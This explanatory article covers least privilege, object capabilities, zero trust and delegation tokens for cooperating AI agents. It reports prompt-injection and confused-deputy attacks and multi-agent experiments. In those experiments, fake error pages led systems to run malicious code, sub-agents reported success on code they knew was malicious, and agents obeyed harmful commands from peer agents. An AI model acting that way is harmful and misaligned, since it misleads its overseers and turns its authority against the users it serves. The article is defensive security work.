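# Least privilege and continuous verification between cooperating AI agents

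## What do least privilege, zero trust and object capabilities mean?

Least privilege is a computer security rule that each program should have only the authority it needs for its task, and only for as long as it needs it. Object capabilities and zero trust are two approaches to designing systems that try to apply this rule. In an object-capability system, a program can use a resource only if it holds an unforgeable reference to that resource, and strict rules govern how it can get one. A zero trust system checks each request anew and grants no trust based on where it comes from. Capabilities date from the 1960s and zero trust from the 2000s, before today's artificial intelligence. Both are relevant to it now because companies let AI programs act on files, money, accounts and messages, and these programs hand work to one another along with the authority to do it.

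Standards bodies have begun to work on this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, in February 2026. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that it received more than 600 formal responses.

### Agents that use tools and hand on work

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is ordinary software that the model can call, for example to open a file or send a payment. The model writes a call, the surrounding program runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then chooses its next step. An agent can also call another agent as a tool. The orchestrator is the agent that receives a task and divides it, and the agents it gives parts to are sub-agents.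 The principal is the person, organisation or program they act for. A delegation chain is the series of grants of authority from the first principal, through each agent, to the one that finally acts.

Suppose a company asks an orchestrator to pay the month's invoices. The orchestrator is allowed to read one folder and pay 20 verified suppliers, up to €5,000 a payment and €30,000 in total, until 18:00. It assigns one sub-agent to read the invoices and another to pay them. One invoice contains a request for payment to a new account.

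That sentence reaches the reading sub-agent in the same stream of text as its instructions, because developers join their instructions to the content the agent has to process. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all of it together. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers fixed that problem with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the user's input as a command. Language models can't be given the same guarantee because they have no internal division between command and data.

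Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in what an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. Developers can train models to rank instructions above data, mark the data as data, or screen for known attacks. David C thinks there is a good chance that these measures will never fully prevent such attacks, and that the possible damage is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that is induced to use its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The classic case concerns a compiler, and David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies.

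A hijacked agent is one whose choices an outside attacker is steering. A misaligned agent pursues ends its principals do not want, with no attacker involved. If the paying sub-agent tries to send money to the new account because of the sentence in the invoice, it has been hijacked. If its training rewarded closing as many invoices as possible, and it pays a bill the company is disputing to close one more, it is misaligned, and this could happen even if every invoice it read were honest. Filtering what an agent reads can prevent a hijacking, but it does not help when the problem is in the model itself. Limits on what the agent can do apply in both cases, though a misaligned agent may look for ways around them throughout the task.

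### Least privilege and complete mediation

The standard statement of least privilege comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which lists it as one of eight design principles. It says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage a program can do when it goes wrong, and gives investigators fewer programs to check when somebody misuses a privilege. For the invoice task, the company tries to define such a set with the single folder, the 20 payees, the two ceilings and the deadline.

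Complete mediation, another of the eight, requires a system to check authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because that result is out of date as soon as someone's authority changes. For agents, complete mediation calls for an enforcement point, meaning a component outside the model that permits or blocks each action. It has to be outside because a model that has just read an attacker's text can't be relied on to judge it. David C likewise wants designers to rely on deterministic safeguards that involve no language model.

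Saltzer and Schroeder also held that systems should refuse access by default, with designers listing what they permit, because people notice a mistaken refusal sooner than mistaken access. If the company leaves a genuine supplier off its list of payees, a payment fails and somebody complains that week. If it instead pays every account not on a blacklist, it can pay one that should have been blocked, and the books may look normal for months.

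### Access lists and capabilities

An access matrix is a table with a row for each person or program that can act and a column for each thing they can act on. If we add a finance clerk and a payroll folder to the invoice company example, its matrix might look like this.

| | Invoice folder | Payment service | Payroll folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance clerk | read, write | pay anyone | read |
| Orchestrator | read | pay within the limits | none |
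| Reading sub-agent | read | none | none |
| Paying sub-agent | none | pay within the limits | none |

A system can store the table by columns, giving each resource an access control list of those who may use it, or by rows, giving each program a list of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference or token that names a resource and grants the right to use it. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Henry Levy's history of capability machines, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word in 1966, in a design for an operating system that would run many users' programs at once. In their design, each computation had its own numbered list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to one object and gave the permitted actions, such as reading a segment of memory but not writing to it. A program referred to a segment by its number on the program's list, so it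 could not even name a segment that the list did not include.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that the matrix is a snapshot, and that row-based and column-based systems differ in how programs make requests and in how the cells change over time. The paper calls it a myth that rows and columns are two ways of writing down the same thing, as many computer scientists had believed.

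Under access lists, a program names a resource with a string that any program could write, such as a file name, and the system looks up whether to allow the request. This leads to ambient authority, which Miller and colleagues define as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". On the Unix operating system, a program opens a file by calling a function with the file's name. The program presents no credential, and whether the call succeeds depends on the account it runs under. If the company takes the easy route and starts its agents under the clerk's account, the clerk's row of permissions applies to all of them. The paying sub-agent can then open the payroll folder or pay a stranger just by making the request, and the payment service has only the clerk's identity to check.

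The company could avoid this by giving every sub-agent its own entry on the lists, but Miller and colleagues knew of no access-list system that treated individual running programs as separate subjects. Administrators have to keep the lists up to date, so they define subjects broadly, usually as user accounts, which change slowly. If an orchestrator starts a new sub-agent for each part of a job, the lists would need a new entry each time.

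Delegation is also awkward because, in the access-list systems surveyed, the power to change one permission on a resource generally came with the power to edit that resource's whole list. An orchestrator that wanted to let a sub-agent read the invoice folder would need the power to let anybody read it, which is more than its task requires. In a capability system, the orchestrator passes one of its own permissions to the sub-agent and leaves every other agent's permissions unchanged.

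### Permission and authority

The cells of the matrix record permissions, but a program's authority can extend much further. Miller's *Robust Composition* (2006) defines a permission as a direct right to use an object, and authority as everything a program can bring about, directly or through others. In Miller's example, a program called Bob has no permission to write to a password file, but another program, Alice, does and writes whatever Bob requests. Bob therefore controls the file even though its cell in the matrix is empty. Miller points out that Saltzer and Schroeder's principle could mean either least permission or least authority, and that the two are very different. For agents, least authority is what matters, because an agent that carries out another agent's request lets that agent use its permissions.

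Working out exactly how much authority a program will end up with is intractable in general, since the answer depends on the behaviour of every program along the way. Miller's way round this is to calculate a set that is certainly large enough to contain it. Let EA be the authority a program will eventually have. Let TA be everything the layout of permissions leaves open, if every program in between does whatever it is permitted to do. Let BA be what remains of TA after taking into account the known behaviour of a few components on which the designer relies. Then

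EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA.

If a harmful effect is absent from either TA or BA, it is also absent from EA and cannot happen by the routes the model covers. If it is present in both, the designer knows only that it might happen. TA is easy to compute but so pessimistic that it would rule out many acceptable designs. BA takes more work to compute but is more useful. Reading the current permissions off the matrix is even easier than computing TA, but it is unsafe because it misses every case like Bob's.

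### Four ways to obtain a reference

Object-capability systems make this kind of reasoning possible by restricting how references spread. Objects, which may be programs or resources, can affect one another only by sending messages along references they hold. Miller finds exactly four ways in which Bob can come to hold a reference to Carol:

1. Initial conditions: Bob already holds the reference at the moment the analysis begins.
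2. Parenthood: Bob creates Carol, and at that moment no other object has a reference to Carol.
3. Endowment: Alice, who holds a reference to Carol, creates Bob and supplies the reference as part of Bob's starting state.
4. Introduction: Alice holds references to both Bob and Carol, and chooses to send Bob a message that contains the reference to Carol.

The invoice task can use all four. The orchestrator starts with references to the folder and the payment service. It creates the reading sub-agent and so holds the only reference to it. It endows that sub-agent with only the folder, and endows the paying sub-agent with the payment service. If the paying sub-agent later needs to read one invoice, the orchestrator can introduce it to that file alone.

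Miller summarizes the principle as "only connectivity begets connectivity". It goes back to the "locality laws" that Carl Hewitt and Henry Baker stated in the 1970s. Two groups of objects with no reference between them can never become connected, because no object can pass a reference from one group to the other. If only a few objects connect two groups, everything that passes between the groups depends on those objects.

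In the invoice task, the orchestrator is the bridge. The reading sub-agent has no reference to the payment service or the paying sub-agent, so the sentence in the invoice cannot move money from there. But the reading sub-agent reports to the orchestrator, which instructs the paying sub-agent. If each of them passes the request along, whoever wrote the invoice gains authority over the company's money without appearing anywhere in the matrix. Judged by the layout of permissions alone (TA), an outsider might be able to redirect a payment.

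A designer who also knows that the payment service pays only the 20 suppliers can set a tighter bound on the possible harm (BA). No money can go to the new account, provided nobody can alter the bank details on file for a supplier. The remaining risk is wrong payments to genuine suppliers, up to €30,000. One way to build such a service is to give the paying sub-agent 20 references, one for each supplier, and no way to pay a bare account number. The sub-agent could then read the account number in the invoice but not use it to make a payment. A payment tool that accepts any account number as text, and checks only whose agent is calling, reintroduces ambient authority.

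The four rules hold only if the platform blocks other routes, such as forged references and shared global variables. Miller's analysis leaves out covert channels, in which programs signal to each other through mechanisms that weren't designed for communication.

The platform must also keep capabilities separate from data, which matters a good deal for agents that work in text. A bearer token is a credential that works for whoever presents it, and it is often just a string of characters. Miller and colleagues compare such credentials to door keys, which a holder can copy and give to anyone. The rule for introductions no longer protects anything, because the giver needs no special reference to the recipient. For example, an agent that can see its own bearer token can paste it into an email.

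A plain reference in an object-capability system gives full and permanent access to whatever it designates, which is often more than the giver wants to grant. Attenuation means deriving a weaker capability from a stronger one and passing on the weaker one. For example, the holder of a capability to read and write a folder might pass on one that can only read it. Revocation means ending authority granted earlier, including any authority derived from it.

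### Zero trust

Zero trust grew out of the defence of company networks. Firms used to guard the boundary of the internal network and trust what was inside, so an intruder who got across could move about freely. The Jericho Forum publicised the case against this in 2004, and John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term "zero trust". NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) defines it as a collection of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions on each request "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". A request from inside the company's network has to meet the same requirements as one from outside. NIST uses the analogy of an airport, where passengers go through security once and are then all trusted in the area near the gates. Zero trust tries to make that area as small as possible by moving the checkpoint closer to each resource. For the invoices,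 this means the payment service checks each request and doesn't trust it any more for having come from the company's own orchestrator.

A zero trust check evaluates who is asking, from what device and in what circumstances, against a policy that may change between requests. A capability fixes which resource a program can ask for and what the program can do with it. A system can use both. For example, the paying sub-agent could present its reference to one supplier, and the enforcement point could still check the time, the running total and whether the orchestrator gave the reference to this agent.

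## How can an agent with legitimate authority be turned against its owner?

An attacker can spend a company's money by influencing a program that already has the authority to pay, without stealing a password or forging a capability. Programmers encountered this problem decades before language models. Object capabilities are a good remedy when a program's code fixes what each capability is for, but they help less when the program decides how to use them based on text it reads.

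### The compiler and the billing file

Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls it a "nearly true story", with inessential details changed. It happened in five steps:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.
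2. The compiler also recorded which features of the programming language customers used, in a file called STAT in the same directory. To make this possible, Tymshare gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX.
3. The company's billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL.
4. A customer found out that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system found that the compiler's licence covered the directory and opened the file. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

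The customer chose the file, and the compiler had the authority to write to it. An access list can't separate this request from a proper one. It can record that the compiler may write to BILL and customers may not, but the request came from the compiler. When the compiler saves its statistics, it also requests to write to a file in SYSX, and neither request shows whether the compiler is acting for Tymshare or for the customer.

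Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but the directory did not yet have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with proper access might want output there. A rule protecting only BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct at first, but became wrong when Tymshare added the licence. To notice this, somebody would have had to check every case where the compiler wrote a file.

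Applying least privilege more strictly would have helped, but only partly. With a licence for STAT alone, the compiler could not have destroyed the billing records. A customer could still have named STAT as the debugging file and destroyed the statistics, and Hardy reminds anyone attempting a solution without capabilities that STAT needs protection too. Narrower authority limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but the deputy can still be tricked into misusing the authority it has.

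Tymshare then added a system call that let a program "switch hats", or specify whether it was using its own authority or its caller's. This solved the compiler's problem, but some applications soon needed more than two hats, and the call did not cover the separate mechanisms that controlled access to things other than files.

Under Hardy's capability solution, the compiler holds a capability for STAT, and the customer passes it another for the debugging output. A customer who has no right to write to BILL has no such capability to pass, and typing the name BILL gives no access because the compiler never opens files by name. Hardy was senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind the capability system KeyKOS, so he had an interest in this answer, but the reasoning does not depend on KeyKOS.

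### Names, keys and references

Miller and colleagues attribute the compiler's mistake to the separation of designation (identifying a resource) from authority (the right to use it). Under access lists, programs receive names separately from rights. At Tymshare, the customer supplied the name, the company supplied the right, and the compiler combined them.

People have used the word "capability" for several designs, so the paper compares access lists with three of them: rows of an access matrix, keys that a holder can copy, and object capabilities.

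| | Access lists | Capabilities as rows | Capabilities as keys | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does naming a resource always convey the authority to use it? | no | unspecified | no | yes |
| Must a program select the authority it uses? | no | no | yes | yes |
| Can programs create new subjects as they run? | not in practice | yes, in practice | yes | yes |
| Does each program manage its own permissions? | not in practice | yes, in practice | yes | yes |
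| Can a resource also hold and use authority? | unspecified | unspecified | no | yes |
| Must the giver have access to the recipient? | unspecified | unspecified | no | yes |
| Rating for confused deputies | danger | danger | better | best |

The column for keys matters for AI agents because bearer tokens work like keys. Someone at a locked door can choose a key for a specific reason or try every key on the ring until one turns. Miller and colleagues warn that trying every key makes a confused deputy likely, since someone else may have chosen which door to open. An agent does this when it gets a "permission denied" message and tries the other passwords in its configuration.

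The deputy therefore has to remember what each authority is for, as well as select the right one. The paper suggests imagining that the deputy ties a label to each key on receiving it. Object capabilities make this easier because the reference arrives inside the request it belongs to. Miller and colleagues conclude that the common kind of attack, in which someone designates a resource they have no right to, "simply cannot occur" in an object-capability system. They do not claim that capabilities stop every confused deputy, and they say that no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs.

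### Android apps that lent out their permissions

The problem later grew much larger with smartphones, which run many programs by different authors. On Android, the user granted each app its own permissions, such as using the camera or sending text messages, and apps could also message each other. In *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011), Felt, Wang and colleagues studied what happens when an app that has a permission performs a task for an app that lacks it.

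The researchers studied 872 apps: the 16 that came with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free ones and the 100 most popular paid ones. They counted an app as at risk if it had permissions and a background component that any other app could contact. By this measure 320 apps, or 37%, were at risk, including 11 of the 16 system apps. An app could still have protected itself by checking who was calling, but the researchers found only one that did so among 50 randomly chosen apps with public components.

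Felt and colleagues built working attacks to test whether the at-risk apps could be exploited. They traced paths through the system apps from public entry points to protected functions, and found 15 vulnerabilities in five apps, all present on every Android 2.2 phone. For example, an app without permission to switch Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or location tracking on or off could get the Settings app to do it. Fifteen is probably an undercount, because the search tool missed some kinds of path and incomplete documentation limited which functions the researchers could test.

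The study considered capabilities as a defence and rejected them. An app could ask its caller to supply a capability, but a carelessly written app might use its own instead. Its developer would have little reason to take more care, because the harm falls on the phone's user and not on the app. Felt and colleagues wanted a defence that the operating system could impose whatever the developer did. In their design, when a deputy D receives a request from an app R, the system cuts D's permissions to those that both hold:

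P(D) after the request = P(D) before ∩ P(R)

This stopped all the attacks they had built. It also meant that some apps would need permissions they never used themselves, just to ask another app for help.

The rule applied to requests but not to replies. If app A asks app B a question and B sends back a malicious answer, A keeps all its permissions while acting on it. Felt and colleagues deliberately left this gap because closing it would break useful apps. One app in their study used a separate barcode scanner to identify a beer, then sent the user's location to a server to find bars that sold it. The scanner had no location permission, so a rule covering replies would have taken that permission away from the beer app before it could send the location. Felt and colleagues judged attacks through replies to be uncommon, but an orchestrator works mostly from its sub-agents' replies.

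### What capabilities can and cannot prevent

Hardy's argument rests on one example, and for a long time nobody had precisely defined what it means for a program to be free of confused deputies. Rajani, Garg and Rezk supplied a definition in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016) and used it to test what capabilities achieve. They worked with a very small programming language in which code belonging to different principals, including an attacker, takes turns to run.

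Let r be a location in memory that the attacker wants to change. Write final(a, r) for the value in r after the whole program has run with attacker code a in it, and alone(c, r) for the value after attacker code c has run by itself, with only the attacker's authority. The program is free of confused-deputy attacks if, for every a and every such r, at least one of these conditions holds:

1. final(a, r) = final(b, r) for every other piece of attacker code b.
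2. alone(c, r) = final(a, r) for some piece of attacker code c.

Under condition 1 the attacker has no influence over the result, and under condition 2 the attacker could have written the same value without a deputy.

The compiler passes this test with capabilities but not under access control. In the attack, the customer tells the compiler which location to write to, which Rajani and colleagues call explicit designation. Capabilities prevent this because the customer can't get a reference to a protected location, and so can't pass one to the compiler.

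In the paper's other examples, the deputy already holds the reference and the attacker affects how the deputy uses it, which the paper calls implicit designation. In one, the deputy copies a value from a place the attacker can write to into a protected place. Rajani and colleagues compare this to SQL injection carried out through a web server. In another, the deputy reads a yes-or-no value that the attacker controls and writes 41 or 42 to a protected location depending on that value. The attacker never names the location, and the capability rules permit every step, but both programs fail the definition.

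Capabilities prevent all confused-deputy attacks in this language if neither the deputy's code nor its initial memory contains a reference to anything the attacker wants to change. This condition leaves the deputy with no authority of its own that the attacker would want to misuse, and the paper concedes that it makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes. The proof concerns a toy language, but the failures carry over to richer languages because those also let programs copy values and choose between branches.

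Rajani and colleagues then prove that a different mechanism, full provenance tracking, prevents every such attack in their language without that restriction. The system labels each value with a lower bound on how trustworthy its sources are, and keeps another label for the sources that influenced which branch the program took. It blocks any write to a protected location if either label ranks below the location's owner. This mechanism adds overhead and blocks some programs that contain no attack.

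Some influence is legitimate. For example, a customer's source file should affect the customer's bill, because a longer file costs more to compile. The definition therefore allows the designer to mark a piece of code as endorsed, which exempts it from the test. The guarantee then does not cover whether the endorsed code is correct.

### An agent that holds two capabilities

Suppose the invoice company's paying sub-agent holds 20 capabilities, one for each supplier. The company owes its printer €1,200 and owes its caterer nothing. The caterer submits a document stating that the printer has transferred the debt to the caterer. The reading sub-agent includes this in its report, the orchestrator passes it on, and the paying sub-agent pays the caterer €1,200 using its capability for that supplier.

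The capability is genuine, the caterer is an approved supplier and the amount is within the limit. An enforcement point that checks those three things will allow the payment. The caterer never needed access to the payment service or to any capability.

In Hardy's repaired compiler, a programmer has decided in advance which capability goes with which purpose. The code that saves statistics uses the statistics capability, whatever a customer types. The paying sub-agent has no such code. Its model chooses a capability based on all the text it is given, including the caterer's claim and any labels for the capabilities' purposes. In the terms of Rajani and colleagues, this is implicit designation, because the agent already holds the capability and the attacker's input affects the choice.

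*What Guides the Agent?* (2026), a study of unauthorised agent behaviour, puts the difficulty in one line:

y = F(q, C)

Here y is the tool call the agent makes, q is the user's request, and C is everything that reaches the agent from outside sources, such as documents and tool results. The paper assumes an agent that is "honest but vulnerable": it does not try to defy the user, but it may mistake content in C for an instruction. Capabilities limit which calls y can be, but they do not separate q's influence on the choice from C's.

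The orchestrator could hand over only the printer's capability when the printer's bill is due. But the orchestrator would then be making the choice, and it also works from reports about the invoices. The company could keep the caterer from influencing the choice by having ordinary software match each payment to an order that a person has approved. Other defences try to keep untrusted text away from the component that makes the choice, but the company can't exclude the invoices entirely, since the task is to pay the proper ones.

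### A formal definition for agents

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define a confused deputy using a set R of permissions. A pair (x, y) is in R if x has permission to access or influence y. An agent acting for a user is a confused deputy when it accesses a target and

(user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R.

In their example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, so it answers. Something similar happened at Tymshare, where a genuine customer with too little authority gave the order. Limiting the agent to permissions that it and the user share, as Felt and colleagues did on Android, would prevent the disclosure.

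The caterer's payment doesn't fit this definition. The user is the company, which may pay the caterer, so (user, target) is in R and a check on shared permissions would pass. The person who lacks authority is the author of a document, not a user. Siu and colleagues classify such a case as indirect prompt injection, which requires that an instruction behind the action came from an unauthenticated source and that the action does not serve the user's task. David C's broader use of "confused deputy" covers both kinds of case, but their defences differ.

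The second requirement exists because agents often have to follow outside instructions. For example, an agent asked to follow an online recipe should use the oven temperature it gives, even though the website is unauthenticated. Deciding whether an action serves the task takes judgement, which Siu and colleagues treat as an oracle, an ideal function that real systems can only approximate. They use a second oracle to identify which inputs acted as instructions, and describe building it as an open problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

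In one of Siu and colleagues' examples, an agent is ordering ingredients, and text on the recipe page names a particular payment card. They call it a violation if the agent uses that card, even though the purchase serves the task, because only the user should choose the card. Yet in their combined formula, the condition on sources holds whenever the action serves the task, so some other part of the formula would have to catch the violation. An attacker who redirects a payment while the agent does its assigned job is trying to create this kind of case. The framework also covers only single agents, and Siu and colleagues say it does not specify how authorisation should carry over when one agent delegates to another.

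### Experiments on agents that trust each other

Delegation can obscure the source of an attacker's text, because a sentence from a web page reaches the orchestrator as part of a sub-agent's report. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested whether this alone could make a system harm its user. They call the result a confused-deputy attack because the sub-agents, in effect, pass on the attacker's requests as their own.

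The researchers tested three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT) with four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash). A user asked the system for something harmless, such as the contents of a web page or file. The attacker controlled only that page or file, which imitated an error report. An attack succeeded if the system then ran a program that would give an outsider control of the computer. They ran each combination of framework, model and wording ten times.

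The table shows results for their main test, which used a web page. For comparison, it includes prompt injections from earlier research and cases where the user asked for the harmful program directly.

| Orchestrator | Average success | Range across models | Earlier injections | Direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 33–88% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 64% | 38–98% | not reported | 1% |
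| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 58% | 60–100% | 1% | 6% |
| Crew AI | 53% | 43–62% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 2–90% | 0% | 50% |

The published averages do not all fit the rates for individual models. The Round-Robin average is lower than the rate for any single model, and simple means across the models would run from about 49% to 77%. With either set of averages, the contrast with the earlier injections is large, most clearly for GPT-4o. That model never ran the harmful program when the user asked for it directly, and it refused outright 72% of the time. In the web-page attack, systems built on GPT-4o ran the program in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator.

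A cautious model can still be part of an unsafe system. In the logs of one AutoGen run, the coding sub-agent refused to write the harmful program. The file-browsing sub-agent then wrote one, with a note that nobody should execute it, and a third component executed it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding sub-agent recognised the program as malicious and put warnings in the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code. Each refusal or warning applied to only one step, and no component was responsible for stopping the whole task.

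Least privilege would have helped here, because reading a file does not require running programs, and a system without a sub-agent that runs code could not have completed this attack. But removing that sub-agent also removes much of the reason for using these frameworks. People choose them for their ability to change course when a first attempt fails, and the attack exploits that flexibility by making the first attempt appear to fail.

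*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested a more direct form of trust, in which one agent asks another to carry out a harmful command. Every model tested complied, including those that had resisted the identical command from a human user or a retrieved document. The test included at least 14 models, among them GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The systems built on those 14 also answered the user's original question correctly, so the user would have had little reason for suspicion. The published table gives only a yes or no for each model, which is weaker evidence of reliability than repeated trials would be. Newer models have since replaced those in both experiments, so the rates may not hold today. The finding that a model's caution depended on who was asking is harder to dismiss, because the command stayed the same.

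*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) attributes the same weakness to how people build these systems, with sub-agents that carry out an orchestrator's instructions without verifying them independently. A compromised agent can also compromise others. In one experiment the survey describes, a single doctored image given to one agent spread through repeated relays to more than a million others and bypassed their safety training. The attacker needed no access to the channels between agents, because each compromised agent passed the image on in its ordinary messages.

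Persistence can be enough even without a command. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) put six agents in a network, one of them an attacker, and had them discuss the answer to a question over several rounds. The paper compares their behaviour with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists use for opinions in groups. In its standard form,

xᵢ(t+1) = sᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − sᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

where xᵢ(t) is agent i's opinion in round t, sᵢ is how firmly it holds to its first opinion, and wᵢⱼ is the weight it gives to agent j. An attacker with sᵢ = 1 never moves, while the others keep shifting towards it. The model fitted the agents' behaviour closely, with a median R² (the share of variation it explains) above 0.95 in most cases. In one example, all five honest agents began with the right answer and the attacker proposed an irrelevant one about pet food. The first honest agent to adopt it was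 the hub, which is the position an orchestrator usually occupies.

Designers can't solve this just by telling agents to distrust each other. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) cites research on what it calls a trust-vulnerability paradox: when agents trust each other more, they complete more tasks but also disclose more than they should and drift further from what they were authorised to do. The paper proposes that systems keep verifying trust, withdraw it when necessary, and use it to decide what each agent may do.

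## How is authority narrowed each time it is passed on?

An orchestrator can't be sure which of its sub-agents an attacker has reached, but it can limit how much authority each one holds. Many systems don't do this. Niyikiza (2026), of the company Tenuo, told a standards mailing list that an agent in a multi-agent workflow receives authority for a whole session or workflow and passes it unchanged to every tool call and sub-agent.

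*Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, calls sharing a credential "impersonation". Its example is a nightclub that admits anyone who knows a member's secret code. A member who tells a friend the code can't shut the friend out later without changing it, and the club can't tell which of the two came in. With delegation, the friend would instead get separate access, which the member could limit or cancel and the club could trace.

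### Wrapping one object in another

In an object-capability system, programmers narrow authority by writing a wrapper, an object that holds a reference to a more powerful object and offers only some of its functions. Suppose the invoice company's payment service can pay any supplier, change bank details and list past payments. A programmer writes a wrapper with a single function, pay(amount), which rejects amounts above €5,000 and otherwise calls the payment service to pay that amount to the printer.

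The orchestrator gives the paying sub-agent a reference to the wrapper and keeps its own reference to the payment service. Under Miller's four rules, the sub-agent can get a reference to the payment service only if something that holds one passes it on, and the wrapper's code never does. The sub-agent has no permission to use the payment service directly but has limited authority over it through the wrapper.

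Wrappers can be nested. The sub-agent could put its own wrapper, with a limit of €1,200, around the first and give the new wrapper to a helper. The new wrapper can only refuse a request or pass it to the layer below, so it can't add authority. Wrappers can also enforce any rule a programmer can write, including one that depends on earlier requests, such as a limit on a running total.

This flexibility has drawbacks. The wrapper has to keep running as long as anyone needs it, and every request passes through every layer. A bug that exposes the inner reference grants all the authority the wrapper was meant to withhold. The method also needs a platform that protects references, and two companies connected over the internet may not share one.

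### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) puts the restrictions in the credential instead. A macaroon is a bearer token with a list of conditions, called caveats, that the service checks on every request. Its holder can add a caveat without contacting the service.

The construction uses HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and produces a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work out the key from the code. Let K be a secret key known only to the service, id the macaroon's identifier, and c₁ to cₙ its caveats. Then

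s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ) for i = 1, …, n.

The macaroon consists of id, the caveats and the last code, sₙ. Each code is the key for computing the next. To add a caveat cₙ₊₁, the holder computes HMAC(sₙ, cₙ₊₁), replaces sₙ with the result and passes on the new macaroon.

To remove the caveat cₙ, a recipient would need sₙ₋₁, the key that produced sₙ, and HMAC can't be run backwards to find it. If the recipient deletes only the caveat's text, the service recomputes the chain from K and gets a final code that doesn't match. Adding a looser caveat doesn't work either, because the service requires every caveat to hold. If one caveat sets a limit of €5,000 and a later one sets €50,000, the limit is still €5,000.

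A caveat can also require proof from a third party. For example, the company could require its approvals service to confirm each payment. To add this caveat, the company creates a fresh key and encrypts one copy for the payment service and another, along with the condition to check, for the approvals service. If the condition holds, the approvals service uses the key to make a second macaroon, which the agent sends with its request. The payment service decrypts its copy of the key and uses it to check the second macaroon. The two services need no direct relationship with each other.

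Macaroons are fast and simple, but only the service that issued one can verify it. Verification requires the secret key K, and anyone who has K can make a macaroon with any caveats, or none. *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), a draft internet standard, makes the same objection to using them across several verifiers. Birgisson and colleagues themselves say that macaroons' only real advantages over older public-key systems are efficiency and ease of adoption. A thief can also use a stolen macaroon wherever its caveats allow.

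### Chains of public-key signatures

Public-key signatures separate the power to issue a credential from the power to check it. The issuer signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but can't forge one. The Simple Public Key Infrastructure (SPKI) applied this to delegation in the 1990s. Biscuit, a newer format, applies it in a way that resembles macaroons:

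1. The issuer writes a first block containing the grant and a new public key, signs the block, and gives the holder the token with the matching private key.
2. To narrow the grant, the holder writes a block of restrictions and creates another pair of keys.
3. The holder signs the new block and new public key with the private key from step 1, then replaces that private key in the token with the new one.

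The next holder can add a block in the same way. Removing a block would require the private key that the previous holder took out of the token. A payment service, a gateway or the receiving sub-agent can check the whole chain with the issuer's public key, which does not let them issue tokens.

Biscuit expresses restrictions in a version of Datalog, a logic programming language, so every verifier must be able to evaluate Datalog. Like macaroons, Biscuits are usually bearer tokens.

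### Asking a server for a narrower token

OAuth is a family of standards that lets a program use someone's account at another service without having the password. The program gets a token from an authorization server, which sets what the token allows. One of these standards, OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693, published in 2020), lets a program trade a token for a narrower one. The orchestrator sends the server its token and requests one that covers a smaller task. The server issues the new token if its policy allows it.

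The new token can record that the sub-agent is acting for the user, and can list earlier agents in the delegation chain. Services don't base access decisions on those earlier entries. A service that receives the token relies on the server that issued it to have narrowed its authority correctly.

*OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) proposes using Token Exchange for agents. It covers how to identify the running agent, get the user's consent and tie each token to its holder, mostly with existing mechanisms.

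The main difference between these methods is whether the issuer takes part in each hand-over.

| | Who narrows the grant? | Must the issuer take part? | Who can check the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | the holder | no, but later requests pass through the wrapper | the wrapper enforces it |
| Macaroon | the holder | no | the issuing service |
| Biscuit | the holder | no | anyone with the issuer's public key |
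| Token Exchange | the authorization server | yes, each time | depends on the token's format |

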